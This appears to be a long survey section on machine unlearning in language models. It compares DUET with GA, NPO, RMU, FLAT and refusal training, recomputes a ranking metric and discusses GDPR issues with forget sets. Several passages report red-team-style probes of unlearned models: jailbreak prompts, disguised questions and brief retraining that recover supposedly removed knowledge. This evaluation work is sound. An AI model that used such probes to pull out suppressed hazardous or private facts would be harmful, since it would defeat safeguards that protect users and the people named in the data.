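Most of the evidence for query-only methods comes from the people who invented them. PMC did well in its own comparison, but that comparison used almost the same measure of forgetting that PMC trains on. DUET's comparison is more useful here because it covers all seven methods in the table of data requirements.

### DUET's head-to-head tests

Zhong and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B for Harry Potter and Zephyr-7B for the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. DUET trained on 100 questions about the novels, or 200 about each WMDP subject. The retain data came from 100 general question-answer pairs, and they used another 100 to test what the model had kept. They tried the other methods on both the original documents and question-answer pairs.

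In the table, the Harry Potter forget score is ROUGE-L on MUSE's 100 questions. The WMDP scores are accuracy on 500 questions per subject, and guessing would score about 25. Each task produces a separate model with its own MMLU score. For Harry Potter, GA and refusal training used question data, while NPO, SimNPO and FLAT used the books.

| Method | Harry Potter, forget | Harry Potter, retain | MMLU | WMDP-Bio | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
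|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 32.13 | 84.29 | 61.46 | 63.70 | 58.12 | 43.68 | 58.12 |
| GA | 0.00 | 75.80 | 36.45 | 24.65 | 25.25 | 33.77 | 48.79 |
| GA with KL penalty | 27.44 | 84.95 | 60.62 | 62.77 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 59.82 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 28.92 | 80.28 | 59.47 | 63.16 | 57.57 | 39.61 | 57.11 |
| SimNPO | 17.60 | 43.09 | 60.40 | 27.10 | 47.37 | 34.22 | 54.25 |
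| RMU with retain data | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.89 | 57.18 | 26.93 | 57.81 |
| FLAT | 0.47 | 58.33 | 58.92 | 25.61 | 27.16 | 24.51 | 23.24 |
| Refusal training | 31.02 | 75.32 | 60.48 | 64.81 | 60.39 | 40.92 | 60.63 |
| DUET | 4.27 | 78.33 | 61.45 | 29.40 | 60.63 | 26.60 | 60.65 |

On Harry Potter, DUET removed most of the forget score and left MMLU unchanged. GA and FLAT forgot more but did more damage. Refusal training barely lowered the forget score, from 32.13 to 31.02, and on WMDP-Bio it slightly raised accuracy.

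On WMDP, DUET needed only 200 questions and an instruction, and it worked about as well as RMU with retain data, a method that needs text containing the knowledge to be forgotten. DUET's accuracy was 2.5 points lower on biology and 0.3 points lower on cybersecurity. With 500 test questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about two points, so both gaps could be due to chance. DUET also scored about three points higher than RMU on MMLU. But DUET and refusal training both scored above the original model there, so something they share, perhaps the retain questions, may have raised their scores.

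DUET made Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-3B forget less than Llama-3.2-3B. On a larger test of 500 Harry Potter questions, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 40.0 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's score fell from 50.4 to 24.6 and Qwen2.5-3B's from 31.9 to 16.7, so about half of each score remained.

The poor result for refusal training is probably due more to the set-up than to the method. The paper's appendix lists training settings for every other method but not for this one. In April 2026, DUET's first author published a follow-up, *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026), which fine-tuned the same model on refusals for forbidden questions and correct answers for other questions. Forgetting was much stronger, with the Harry Potter score falling to 0.3, but the model refused too much. Its retain score dropped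 from 84.3 to 49.6 and its MMLU score from 60.8 to 50.2. Refusal training can therefore suppress answers thoroughly without a forget response, but the result depends heavily on the training data and settings.

The follow-up also found a weakness in DUET by testing it on multiple-choice questions about neighbouring subjects, such as *Fantastic Beasts*, with "I do not know" among the options. When one long instruction combined several goals, DUET's accuracy on these questions fell from 57.3% to 26.8%, and MMLU fell to 49.9. Zhong, Liu and Zhu then gave the frozen copy a separate instruction for each kind of question and added training questions near the boundary. With DUET's original loss, accuracy on neighbouring subjects rose to 57.6% and the forget score was still only 3.2. The loss evidently didn't cause the drop in accuracy, but the better result took more data and more instructions than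 DUET's row in the requirements table suggests.

### Recomputing the performance shift

Zhong and colleagues rank the methods by a "performance shift", the falls in two forget scores plus the changes in two utility scores. The forget scores overlap, because the 500-question test is an expanded version of MUSE's 100 questions. For GA on question-answer pairs, the sum is:

(32.13 − 0) + (39.99 − 0) + (75.80 − 84.29) + (36.45 − 61.46) = 32.13 + 39.99 − 8.49 − 25.01 = 38.62

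This puts GA third in the main table, although the model lost 25 points on MMLU. Guessing scores 25 on MMLU, so the model started only about 36 points above chance and lost more than two-thirds of that margin. The sum obscures this loss because it counts the same success at forgetting twice. Averaging the two forget scores before adding the changes in utility gives a different result.

| Method | Published shift | Shift with forget scores averaged |
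|---|---|---|
| DUET | 55.9 | 25.0 |
| FLAT | 42.5 | 7.0 |
| GA | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| GA with KL penalty | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Refusal training | −6.6 | −8.3 |
| SimNPO | −9.2 | −25.7 |

GA now ranks below GA with a KL penalty, which hardly forgot anything. DUET stays first, and its lead over FLAT grows from 13 points to 18.

It is safer to read the scores separately than to rely on either sum, because ROUGE-L and MMLU points measure different things. GA and FLAT beat DUET on forgetting, and GA and NPO with KL penalties beat it on retain questions. However, each of these methods did badly on the other measure, while DUET did well on both. SFR, which appears only in the paper's appendix, came closest to DUET's balance, scoring 13.2 on the 500 forget questions, 71.9 on the retain questions and 58.3 on MMLU.

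### When the question changes form

Zhong and colleagues had DUET, which was trained only on questions, continue Harry Potter passages. They also tested other methods this way and measured retention. The test used 100 passages made from forget questions and 100 general passages.

| Method | Forget passages (lower is better) | Retain passages (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 26.48 | 65.75 |
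| NPO | 4.82 | 50.16 |
| SimNPO | 31.29 | 64.72 |
| FLAT | 0.75 | 1.98 |
| Refusal training | 35.67 | 70.39 |
| DUET | 7.14 | 55.26 |
| DUET trained on statements | 1.58 | 67.19 |

DUET still forgot when tested on passages, but its retain score fell by more than ten points, compared with six on questions. NPO, which had forgotten little when tested on questions, forgot passages slightly better than DUET, perhaps because passages resemble the books it trained on. FLAT lost almost all ability to continue harmless text.

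For the last row, the researchers rewrote DUET's training questions as statements and changed the instruction to one about continuing text. This restored the retain score and improved forgetting. Because they changed the data and the instruction together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, it suggests that training only on questions teaches the model to distinguish forbidden questions from harmless ones, and that the model makes this distinction less accurately for other kinds of text.

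*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 facts about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster with both direct and reverse questions. A direct question names the event and asks for a fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the event, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" The researchers asked each question in several wordings and counted a fact as forgotten only if no wording revealed it. The table gives the percentage of facts that Llama-3.2-3B still revealed. Gradient difference is GA with a retain loss.

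| Method | Trained on direct questions: direct test | Trained on direct questions: reverse test | Trained on both kinds: direct test | Trained on both kinds: reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 8 | 96 |

Training with NPO on direct questions seemed to remove most of the facts, but the model still revealed 92% of them when asked reverse questions. Adding reverse questions and more varied retain data to the training fixed this for NPO but hardly improved RMU. Peleg and colleagues noticed that RMU disrupted the model's answers whenever the capitalised word "Challenger" appeared, even in unrelated questions. The reverse question above doesn't contain that word, which may be why the fact came back.

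These results create a problem for query-only methods, because reverse questions and statements that join a question to its answer both contain the knowledge to be removed. A user who wants forgetting to hold in every form may have to put the sensitive facts into the forget inputs, even if the method doesn't require forget responses. Peleg and colleagues didn't test DUET, so an instruction naming the whole subject might cover both directions without such questions.

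### Comparisons by other researchers

A test of data requirements would be fairer if people with no stake in any of the methods ran it. The available comparisons are only partly independent, and none includes DUET or PMC.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared their own method, UUE, with six of the older methods on TOFU. They had a reason to favor UUE but no obvious reason to favor one older method over another. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for Llama-2-7B after it unlearned 5% of TOFU's authors.

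| Method | Forget data besides the question | Forget questions (lower is better) | Retain questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| GA | Answer | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| NPO | Answer | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| RMU | Answer | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| DPO | Answer and refusal | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| FLAT | Answer and refusal | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Refusal training | Refusal | 0.52 | 0.87 |

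Refusal training, the only one of the six methods that doesn't use the forget responses, had the lowest forget score and nearly the highest retain score. DPO and FLAT, which need the most forget data, did no better than GA at forgetting. These results are good evidence that extra forget data doesn't lower the forget score, but weak evidence about removal, because refusals lower ROUGE-L whether or not the information has been removed. All six methods failed on TOFU's forget quality, which compares the model with a retrained one.

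Forget quality doesn't clearly rank the methods either, because papers report very different values for the same method. For NPO on 5% of TOFU, Wang, Liu and colleagues report a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, while *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* reports 0.965 with Llama-3.2-3B. By this measure, NPO looks like a complete failure in the first paper and almost identical to retraining in the second. On 10% of TOFU with a Llama 3 model, Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report 0.029 for NPO and 0.084 for FLAT. The choice of model and training settings evidently matters at least as much as the choice of loss.

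*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, published in August 2026, is the most independent of these comparisons. Its researchers, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, applied methods invented elsewhere to the same starting model. One method, AltPO, trains on plausible alternative answers as well as the forget response. On 10% of TOFU, forget quality was 0.94 for NPO, 0.98 for SimNPO and 0.99 for AltPO. The test found no difference between any of these three and a retrained model, so the alternative answers brought no clear gain. RMU scored 0.58. Two methods that work through the prompt and don't change the weights scored below 0.01.

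*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares 12 methods on WMDP with Llama-3.1-8B. It measures how much accuracy fell, relative to its starting level, on the WMDP questions and on neighbouring MMLU subjects such as virology.

| Method | Fall on WMDP | Fall on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 55% | 57% |
| RMU | 48% | 28% |
| SimNPO | 32% | 23% |
| NPO | 29% | 16% |
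| DPO | 9% | 7% |

DPO, which has the heaviest data requirements, again forgot the least. But it needs refusals, and the WMDP documents contain no questions to refuse, so this benchmark may suit it badly. RMU gave the best balance on WMDP but forgot the least of the six methods in Wang, Liu and colleagues' TOFU test, so a method's ranking on one benchmark is a poor guide to its ranking on another.

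### Refusal or removal

ROUGE-L can't distinguish a model that has completely forgotten Harry's school house from one that retains the fact but begins every reply about the novels with "Unfortunately". Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model merely refuses "on the surface" while keeping the knowledge.

A very low score may be a sign of refusal. In the MUSE results for attention smoothing, a model retrained without the Harry Potter books still scored 30.3 on questions about them, because it could guess and had learned some facts from elsewhere. DUET's score of 4.27 comes from a different model, so the two aren't directly comparable, but a score that close to zero is more likely to come from refusing to answer than from answering without being trained on the books.

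Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP prevent the model from simply declining, but their results are hard to interpret for DUET. These tests usually compare the model's scores for A, B, C and D as the next token, and DUET's loss changes those same first-token scores. Accuracy near chance could therefore mean that the model has lost the knowledge or only that training has distorted these scores.

Lizzo and Heck use the term "behavioural forgetting" for when a model appears to have forgotten on one particular set of test questions. But privacy requires what they call "information inaccessibility", which means that nobody can recover the information by any of a stated range of methods. They use "access path" for each way of reaching the same information, such as a paraphrase, a translation or further training.

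Their experiment changes only the language. They translated TOFU into several languages, removed 10% of its fictitious authors from a Llama 3 model with their own method, UNLEARN, and applied TOFU's forget-quality test in each language. After unlearning in English, the model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Testing only in English would have missed this failure. The result covers one method and fictitious authors, and other methods may behave differently.

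*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* seems to contradict this, because translated questions drew out only about 3% of the answers, and none in Hindi, Arabic or Japanese. But it may have missed leaks because it counted them with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. A correct reply in Hindi script shares no words with an English reference, so if the researchers kept the English references, they could hardly have detected a leak.

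The same researchers found much more leakage when they reworded English questions to draw out the answers. NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU leaked in 73% to 84% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. An automatic judge decided what counted as a leak, and a person who checked ten of its decisions agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak, so the true rates may be lower. Running the same test on a retrained model would show how many of the apparent leaks are guesses.

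Further training is another way to look for hidden knowledge. When Ataee and Triantafillou briefly retrained their unlearned models, RMU's accuracy on WMDP rose by 27 points. GA's hardly rose, but GA had already ruined the model, so accuracy can stay low because the model is damaged rather than because the knowledge is gone. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) similarly found that after unlearning with versions of GA, NPO, RMU and a fourth method, the knowledge tended to remain recoverable or the model lost much of its general ability.

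All of these methods train on text containing the knowledge, so training on the answers evidently doesn't guarantee removal. It is still unclear whether query-only methods do worse. Lizzo and Heck propose testing in three stages: the original questions, then the same questions in other forms, then deliberate attempts at recovery. DUET does well on the original questions and fairly well on passages. To test deliberate recovery, Zhong and colleagues disguised the purpose of 100 Harry Potter questions and had a language model judge the replies. These attempts recovered the information 36% of the time with DUET, 38% with FLAT, 40% with GA and 44% with SimNPO. By this measure, DUET was no worse than methods that need the answers.

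## Obtaining the data in practice

Removal requests usually don't come with a forget set, as benchmarks do. Suppose a chatbot tells strangers where Jane Doe lives, and she asks the company to stop it. To use GA, NPO, DPO or FLAT, someone at the company has to write "Jane Doe lives at 12 Mill Lane" in a training file. Refusal training and DUET need the question "Where does Jane Doe live?" but not the address.

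### Copying private data in order to remove it

A training file that contains the address is a new copy of the data Jane Doe wants removed. Logs and backups may preserve that copy, and if an outside company's model writes paraphrases for the forget set, that company receives the address too. The chatbot's owner may also want to keep the file to repeat the unlearning on its next model.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both the erasure request and the forget set. Article 17 gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay if, for example, the company no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully. Exceptions include freedom of expression and legal claims. Under Article 12, the company has one month to respond, which it can extend to three if requests are complex or numerous. Article 5 requires personal data to be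 "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. A company that builds a forget set has to follow this principle too, because the law counts storing and even erasing personal data as processing.

None of this forbids using forget responses. The GDPR lets a company process data to meet a legal obligation, and a database operator also has to look up a row before deleting it. But whether the processing is necessary depends on the alternatives. A company would find it harder to justify the extra copy of the address that NPO requires if a query-only method removed the address as thoroughly. If the query-only method only taught the model to refuse, the company could argue that it needed the address to achieve real erasure. How much knowledge DUET leaves in the weights is still an open question, and it therefore matters legally as well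 as technically.

Regulators' guidance leaves room for judgment. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so the GDPR can apply to the model itself. It also said that authorities may in some cases order a company to erase a training set or a whole model. The French authority, CNIL, accepted in February 2025 guidance that cost or technical difficulty can sometimes justify turning down a request.

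A query-only forget set is still personal data. "Where does Jane Doe live?" contains her name, and a file of such questions shows who has asked the company to forget them. The company also needs the address to test whether the model still gives it, but can keep the address out of training and delete it after the test.

A forget set of dangerous knowledge can itself be a hazard. WMDP's biology documents are published papers, but selecting the relevant ones from a huge database also produces a reading list for misuse. Li and colleagues let anyone download the cybersecurity documents, but people have to request access to the biology ones. With copyrighted works, the difficulty is that the forget set is another copy. A novelist who objects to a company copying her books may also object to this one, even if it is made to remove them from a model.

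Refusals carry less risk, but someone has to write them and check that they don't reveal what they are meant to withhold. For example, "I can't discuss Jane Doe's bankruptcy" confirms that there was one, while "I don't have that information" reveals nothing. A company that uses one template only has to check one sentence, but if a language model writes a separate refusal for each question, as in SNAP, someone has to read them all.

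Sometimes the company can't supply the forget response at all, because it has deleted its training data or adapted somebody else's model.

### Where DUET's questions came from

Zhong and colleagues trained DUET on 1,319 tokens of Harry Potter questions instead of the roughly 1,440,000 tokens in the books, but they needed the books to produce those questions.

They could probably have written similar questions anyway, because Harry Potter is famous and many readers could ask about the school houses or the characters' pets. Questions are also easy to write when the kind of fact is known and only the answer is missing. A company could keep a standard list ("Where does … live?", "What is …'s phone number?") and insert the name from each request. Zhong and colleagues didn't test questions written this way, so we don't know whether they would work as well.

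It is much harder to write questions about a forgotten newspaper article, or about a technical field the writer doesn't understand. In these cases, even a query-only method needs the source or a person who knows it. But the method keeps the answers out of the training file and allows the source to be discarded sooner.

### How much of the forget set is necessary

The full books may also be too large a baseline, because older methods may not need all of them. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested RMU and NPO on small parts of the WMDP and MUSE forget sets and found that a random 5% matched the result of the full set. For Harry Potter, 5% would be about 72,000 tokens, or 55 times the size of DUET's forget set, compared with a thousand times for the full books.

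Smaller sets need longer training. RMU normally makes one pass through the WMDP documents, but with 1% of the biology documents, it took more than 70 passes for the model to forget as much. That is at least 70% as much text as one pass through the full set, so using a smaller set reduces the work of collecting documents but reduces computation very little. Models unlearned from small subsets may also recover the knowledge more easily after further training.

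Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to keywords. A few important terms seem to drive most of the unlearning, and even a small sample of documents contains many of them. RMU's standard set-up for WMDP uses only the first 600 of about 25,000 available articles. The finding helps with broad subjects that many documents cover, but not with a single fact such as Jane Doe's address.

The choice of forget examples can affect how much unlearning damages other knowledge. *UPCORE* (2025) compared forget sets of question-answer pairs on different Wikipedia topics and measured how much the model's internal activations varied within each set. The model lost more utility when it unlearned sets with more varied activations. The paper recommends removing outliers, which are questions unlike the rest of the set.

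### Incomplete and rewritten documents

A company may have only fragments or paraphrases of the text it wants to remove. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, whose altered WMDP biology documents worked with NPO, also tried them with RMU. Two versions contained watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that some developers add to AI-generated text so that they can recognise it later. A forget set written by such a developer's model would also contain watermarks.

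| Documents used for unlearning | WMDP accuracy (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Original documents | 32.3 | 56.9 |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.8 | 56.3 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 31.4 | 56.8 |
| Watermarked with KGW | 31.3 | 56.9 |
| Watermarked with SynthID | 32.2 | 56.8 |

None of these changes made much difference. Each model also got mostly the same questions wrong as the model unlearned from the original documents, with an overlap of over 93%. A much stronger KGW watermark, which made the text repetitive and ungrammatical, weakened forgetting, leaving accuracy at 37.6%.

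On the Harry Potter books, NPO removed nearly all the tested knowledge with every version of the text, but the rewritten text also made the model lose more of the knowledge it should have kept. The score for that knowledge fell from 66.9 before unlearning to 57.2 with the original text and 50.7 with the rewritten text.

Unlearning probably would not work if a company blacked out the private details and used only the rest of the text. In a further test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a language model pick out the words most closely connected with the dangerous subject, then ran RMU on those words alone. This made the model forget about as much as running RMU on the full documents did. In private documents, the words that unlearning relies on are probably the same ones a privacy officer would black out.

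The damage in these tests was also fairly mild. In the example the researchers show, rewriting preserved 94.5% of the important words and masking preserved 89.4%, more than the roughly 70% that random masking should leave. The researchers made both versions from the complete documents, so neither test covers a company that has lost its source and must reconstruct it from memory.

### Forget sets written by a language model

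Another option is to have a language model write the forget set. This could replace a great deal of expert work. To build WMDP's forget set, specialists first defined the threat, then chose the relevant subfields, found suitable databases and filtered the documents. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, tried to do without all this and start from nothing more than the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". Their generator was GPT-4o-mini:

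1. List 10 subfields of the subject.
2. For each subfield, write 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD. This gives 800 bullet points.
3. Write five short textbook chapters on each bullet point, or 4,000 in total.
4. Split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning, where 25% is chance. RR and ELM are two other methods that train on plain text. The last column shows results with a simpler forget set, in which GPT-4o-mini listed facts about the subject.

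| Model and method | Expert documents | Textbook sentences | Listed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before unlearning | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 30.9 | 30.9 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B, RR | 28.0 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 32.3 | 34.0 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, before unlearning | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 27.8 | 49.2 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, RR | 29.2 | 37.7 | 67.2 |
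| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 56.7 | 45.0 | 51.3 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the textbook sets as comparable to the expert ones, which is fair for cybersecurity but generous for biology. Their overall score weights forgetting and general ability equally. For biology, its average over the six combinations in the table is 22.4 for the expert documents and 17.8 for the textbook sentences. For cybersecurity, the averages are 15.0 and 17.3, but the expert average includes one run that ruined the model's mathematical ability. Without that run, the two sets are about equal.

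Poorly chosen documents can be worse than either. Using RMU with one cybersecurity set, which other researchers had scraped from a website about hacking competitions, reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school math problems from 75.3% to 1.8%.

On Harry Potter, the textbook sentences outperformed excerpts from the novels. This is encouraging for anyone without a copy of the work, but it depends on GPT-4o-mini being able to write accurately about the books. Asked about Jane Doe, it would give no information or make something up. A commercial model may also refuse to write the most dangerous parts of a biosecurity textbook, which matter most.

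### Asking the model what it knows

The model to be unlearned is in one respect a better source of forget data, because it can generate text that reflects what it has actually learned. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the model this way in BiForget, a method that handles two kinds of request.

For a whole subject, the model lists characters or concepts and then writes questions, answers and short texts about them. BiForget periodically checks how much variety the new texts add and stops when the gain is negligible. It then tries to bring out knowledge that ordinary prompts miss. It uses 1,000 prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards and has the model write more question-answer pairs, keeping those the model seems to have memorised.

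For a single item, such as "Ron is 16 years old", the user has to supply the statement, and the model rephrases it in many ways to keep the fact from leaking when someone words a question differently. But rephrasing turns one sentence about Jane Doe's address into many, which is hard to reconcile with data minimisation unless the paraphrases clearly improve the result.

The improvement varies a lot between methods. On 1% of TOFU, the paraphrases raised NPO's forget quality from 0.27 to 0.33 and RMU's from 0.77 to 0.79. With another method, OBLIVIATE, forget quality rose from 0.08 to 0.92.

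BiForget's Harry Potter set has 4,122 chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 528,000 tokens. That is about half as much text as the books, by the researchers' count, and a fifth as much as the textbook-style set, but still about 400 times the size of DUET's set of questions. Generating it took five hours on one high-end graphics processor. When Xu, Du and colleagues used NPO with a KL penalty, the model scored 20.8 for retained knowledge with BiForget's text, 14.5 with the books and 9.3 with the textbook-style text. A retrained model scored 74.5, so unlearning badly damaged the model even with the best of the three forget sets.

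On WMDP, BiForget did slightly better than the official documents for biology and worse for cybersecurity. With RMU, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell to 26.5% on biology (28.4% with the official documents) and to 28.6% on cybersecurity (26.3%). The researchers attribute the difference to the model knowing less about cybersecurity, which made the forget set it wrote on that subject worse. It had answered only 47% of the cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning.

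Both projects value variety, and Zhu and colleagues found that their more varied sets gave better results. This seems to contradict *UPCORE*, which linked variety to damage. Both findings can be true if different kinds of variety matter. Varied wordings of facts about one subject may help the forgetting to generalise, while examples that stray from the subject add unrelated knowledge to the forget set.

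### From a request to a forget set

A songwriter who wants a chatbot to stop reciting a song can provide the lyrics, but it is less obvious which documents the company should train against. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark for choosing these documents, built from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books.

The words of a well-known song can appear in unexpected places. Researchers found parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one collection of training text. Across the web, its lyrics appear in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A song's words can also appear in text collected before its release. About a fifth of the words in "Red Terror", a 2025 song by The Weeknd, matched such text because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

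For each test, Jha and colleagues chose up to 50 works that a model could recite. They gave the model 100 characters of a work and counted the passage as extractable if the model assigned a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 100 characters. They compared two ways of building the forget set. One was to search large collections of training text for passages that resembled the requested works. The other was to use the test passages themselves, which gives the method an unrealistic advantage.

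Across six models, unlearning with SimNPO on the search results reduced the number of extractable passages from the works to be forgotten by only about 21% on average, and from other works by 23% to 26%. Using the test passages instead reduced the number from the works to be forgotten by 99.4%, but also reduced the number from other works by 86.3%.

The next table shows the results for different unlearning methods, averaged over three models. UNDIAL takes the scores from a frozen copy of the model, lowers the score of the correct next token, and trains the model to match the result, so it needs a forget response. The last column is the average change on six tests of general ability.

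| Forget set and method | Fall for requested works | Fall for other works | General ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results, SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Search results, UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Search results, RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages, SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages, UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Test passages, RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

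The same search results led to almost no forgetting with SimNPO and almost complete forgetting with UNDIAL. Part of this gap probably comes from the settings, since UNDIAL went through the forget set twice and SimNPO once, and SimNPO's forget loss had only an eighth of the weight. Still, a company that copies a forget set from someone else's successful project cannot count on the same result with a different method.

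No combination removed the requested works and spared the others. Jha and colleagues suggest that this is because songs share so many phrases. Another reason may be that their retain data consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages and no lyrics, so training included no examples of songs to keep. In the EASE experiments, the retain examples closest to the forget set helped most, and a similar choice might have helped here.

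With the test passages, UNDIAL left general ability intact and lowered accuracy on factual questions about the songs and books by only 2.6 points. The main collateral loss was the ability to recite other works. How much this matters depends on the company. Many companies would be happy to lose that ability for recent songs, but a chatbot that can no longer quote a public-domain poem is less useful.

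One example in CleanSlate also complicates the idea of deleting a work from a model. The chorus of "Drive", another 2025 song by The Weeknd, is so repetitive that two models trained before its release assigned high probabilities to some of its lines. Retraining without the song would not stop a model from continuing it. The songwriter's request is about the model's outputs, so searching the training data cannot fully satisfy it.

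Searching for documents by their influence on the model might work better than searching by shared words. *GRACE* (2026) starts with a few examples of the unwanted output and calculates how training on them would change the model's weights. It then searches a larger collection for a small set of documents that together would change the weights in nearly the same way, and uses those as the forget set. For the retain set, it ignores that direction of change and picks documents that represent the rest. In most of its tests, this preserved more utility than earlier selection methods for a similar amount of forgetting. The user still needs the examples and access to a large collection of text.

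### Specifying only what to keep

*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) uses no forget set. The user supplies a retain set that describes what the model should keep, and training removes everything else. The method is intended for specialised products such as medical chatbots, which need to handle a fairly short list of useful requests but could receive endless harmful ones.

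The model provides its own text to forget. It writes samples on any subject, and training minimises:

L(θ) = λ × [average of log p(x; θ) over texts x that the model writes] − (1 − λ) × [average of log p(x; θ) over D_r]

The second part is ordinary training on the retain set. The first part resembles gradient ascent, but it has a lower limit because the texts come from the model itself. The model reaches this limit when it gives every possible next token the same probability, and it then produces random text. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give −0.94 for one token, and four equal probabilities give the minimum, −1.39.

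Sasaki and colleagues therefore add a check outside the model. If the model's probabilities for a given prompt are close to equal, the system replies "I can't answer the instruction." The method needs no forget inputs or forget responses, but it uses one refusal template. It also needs far more retain data than DUET. The medical version used about 52,000 medical instructions with answers.

The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B. Jailbreak prompts are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards.

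| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice questions, accuracy | 50.6% | 47.5% |
| Harmful replies to jailbreak prompts | 29.2% | 0.3% |
| School math problems (GSM8K), accuracy | 71.3% | 0.4% |
| MMLU, accuracy | 44.2% | 23.1% |

Training on the same medical data alone raised the rate of harmful replies to jailbreak prompts to 45.9%. Conventional unlearning, which added 40,000 harmful examples, left the rate at 42.1%, so the examples hardly helped against prompts that were worded differently. Forgetting everything outside medicine worked much better, but the resulting model can't do arithmetic and does no better than guessing on general knowledge.

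The forgetting is also easy to undo. After further training on 400 ordinary instructions, the model gave harmful replies about 40% of the time. Sasaki and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for models that nobody will train again.

The method would not help the company Jane Doe wrote to, because a general chatbot has to keep most of what it knows. A hospital could use it for its chatbot, but the method removes the least knowledge on topics close to the subject it is meant to preserve. The medical model often still answered questions about health and biology, even when they came from general tests. If Jane Doe wanted the hospital's model to forget her diagnosis, the training that protects its medical knowledge might also protect the diagnosis. Sasaki and colleagues tested harmful requests and no personal facts, so their results don't show whether this would happen.
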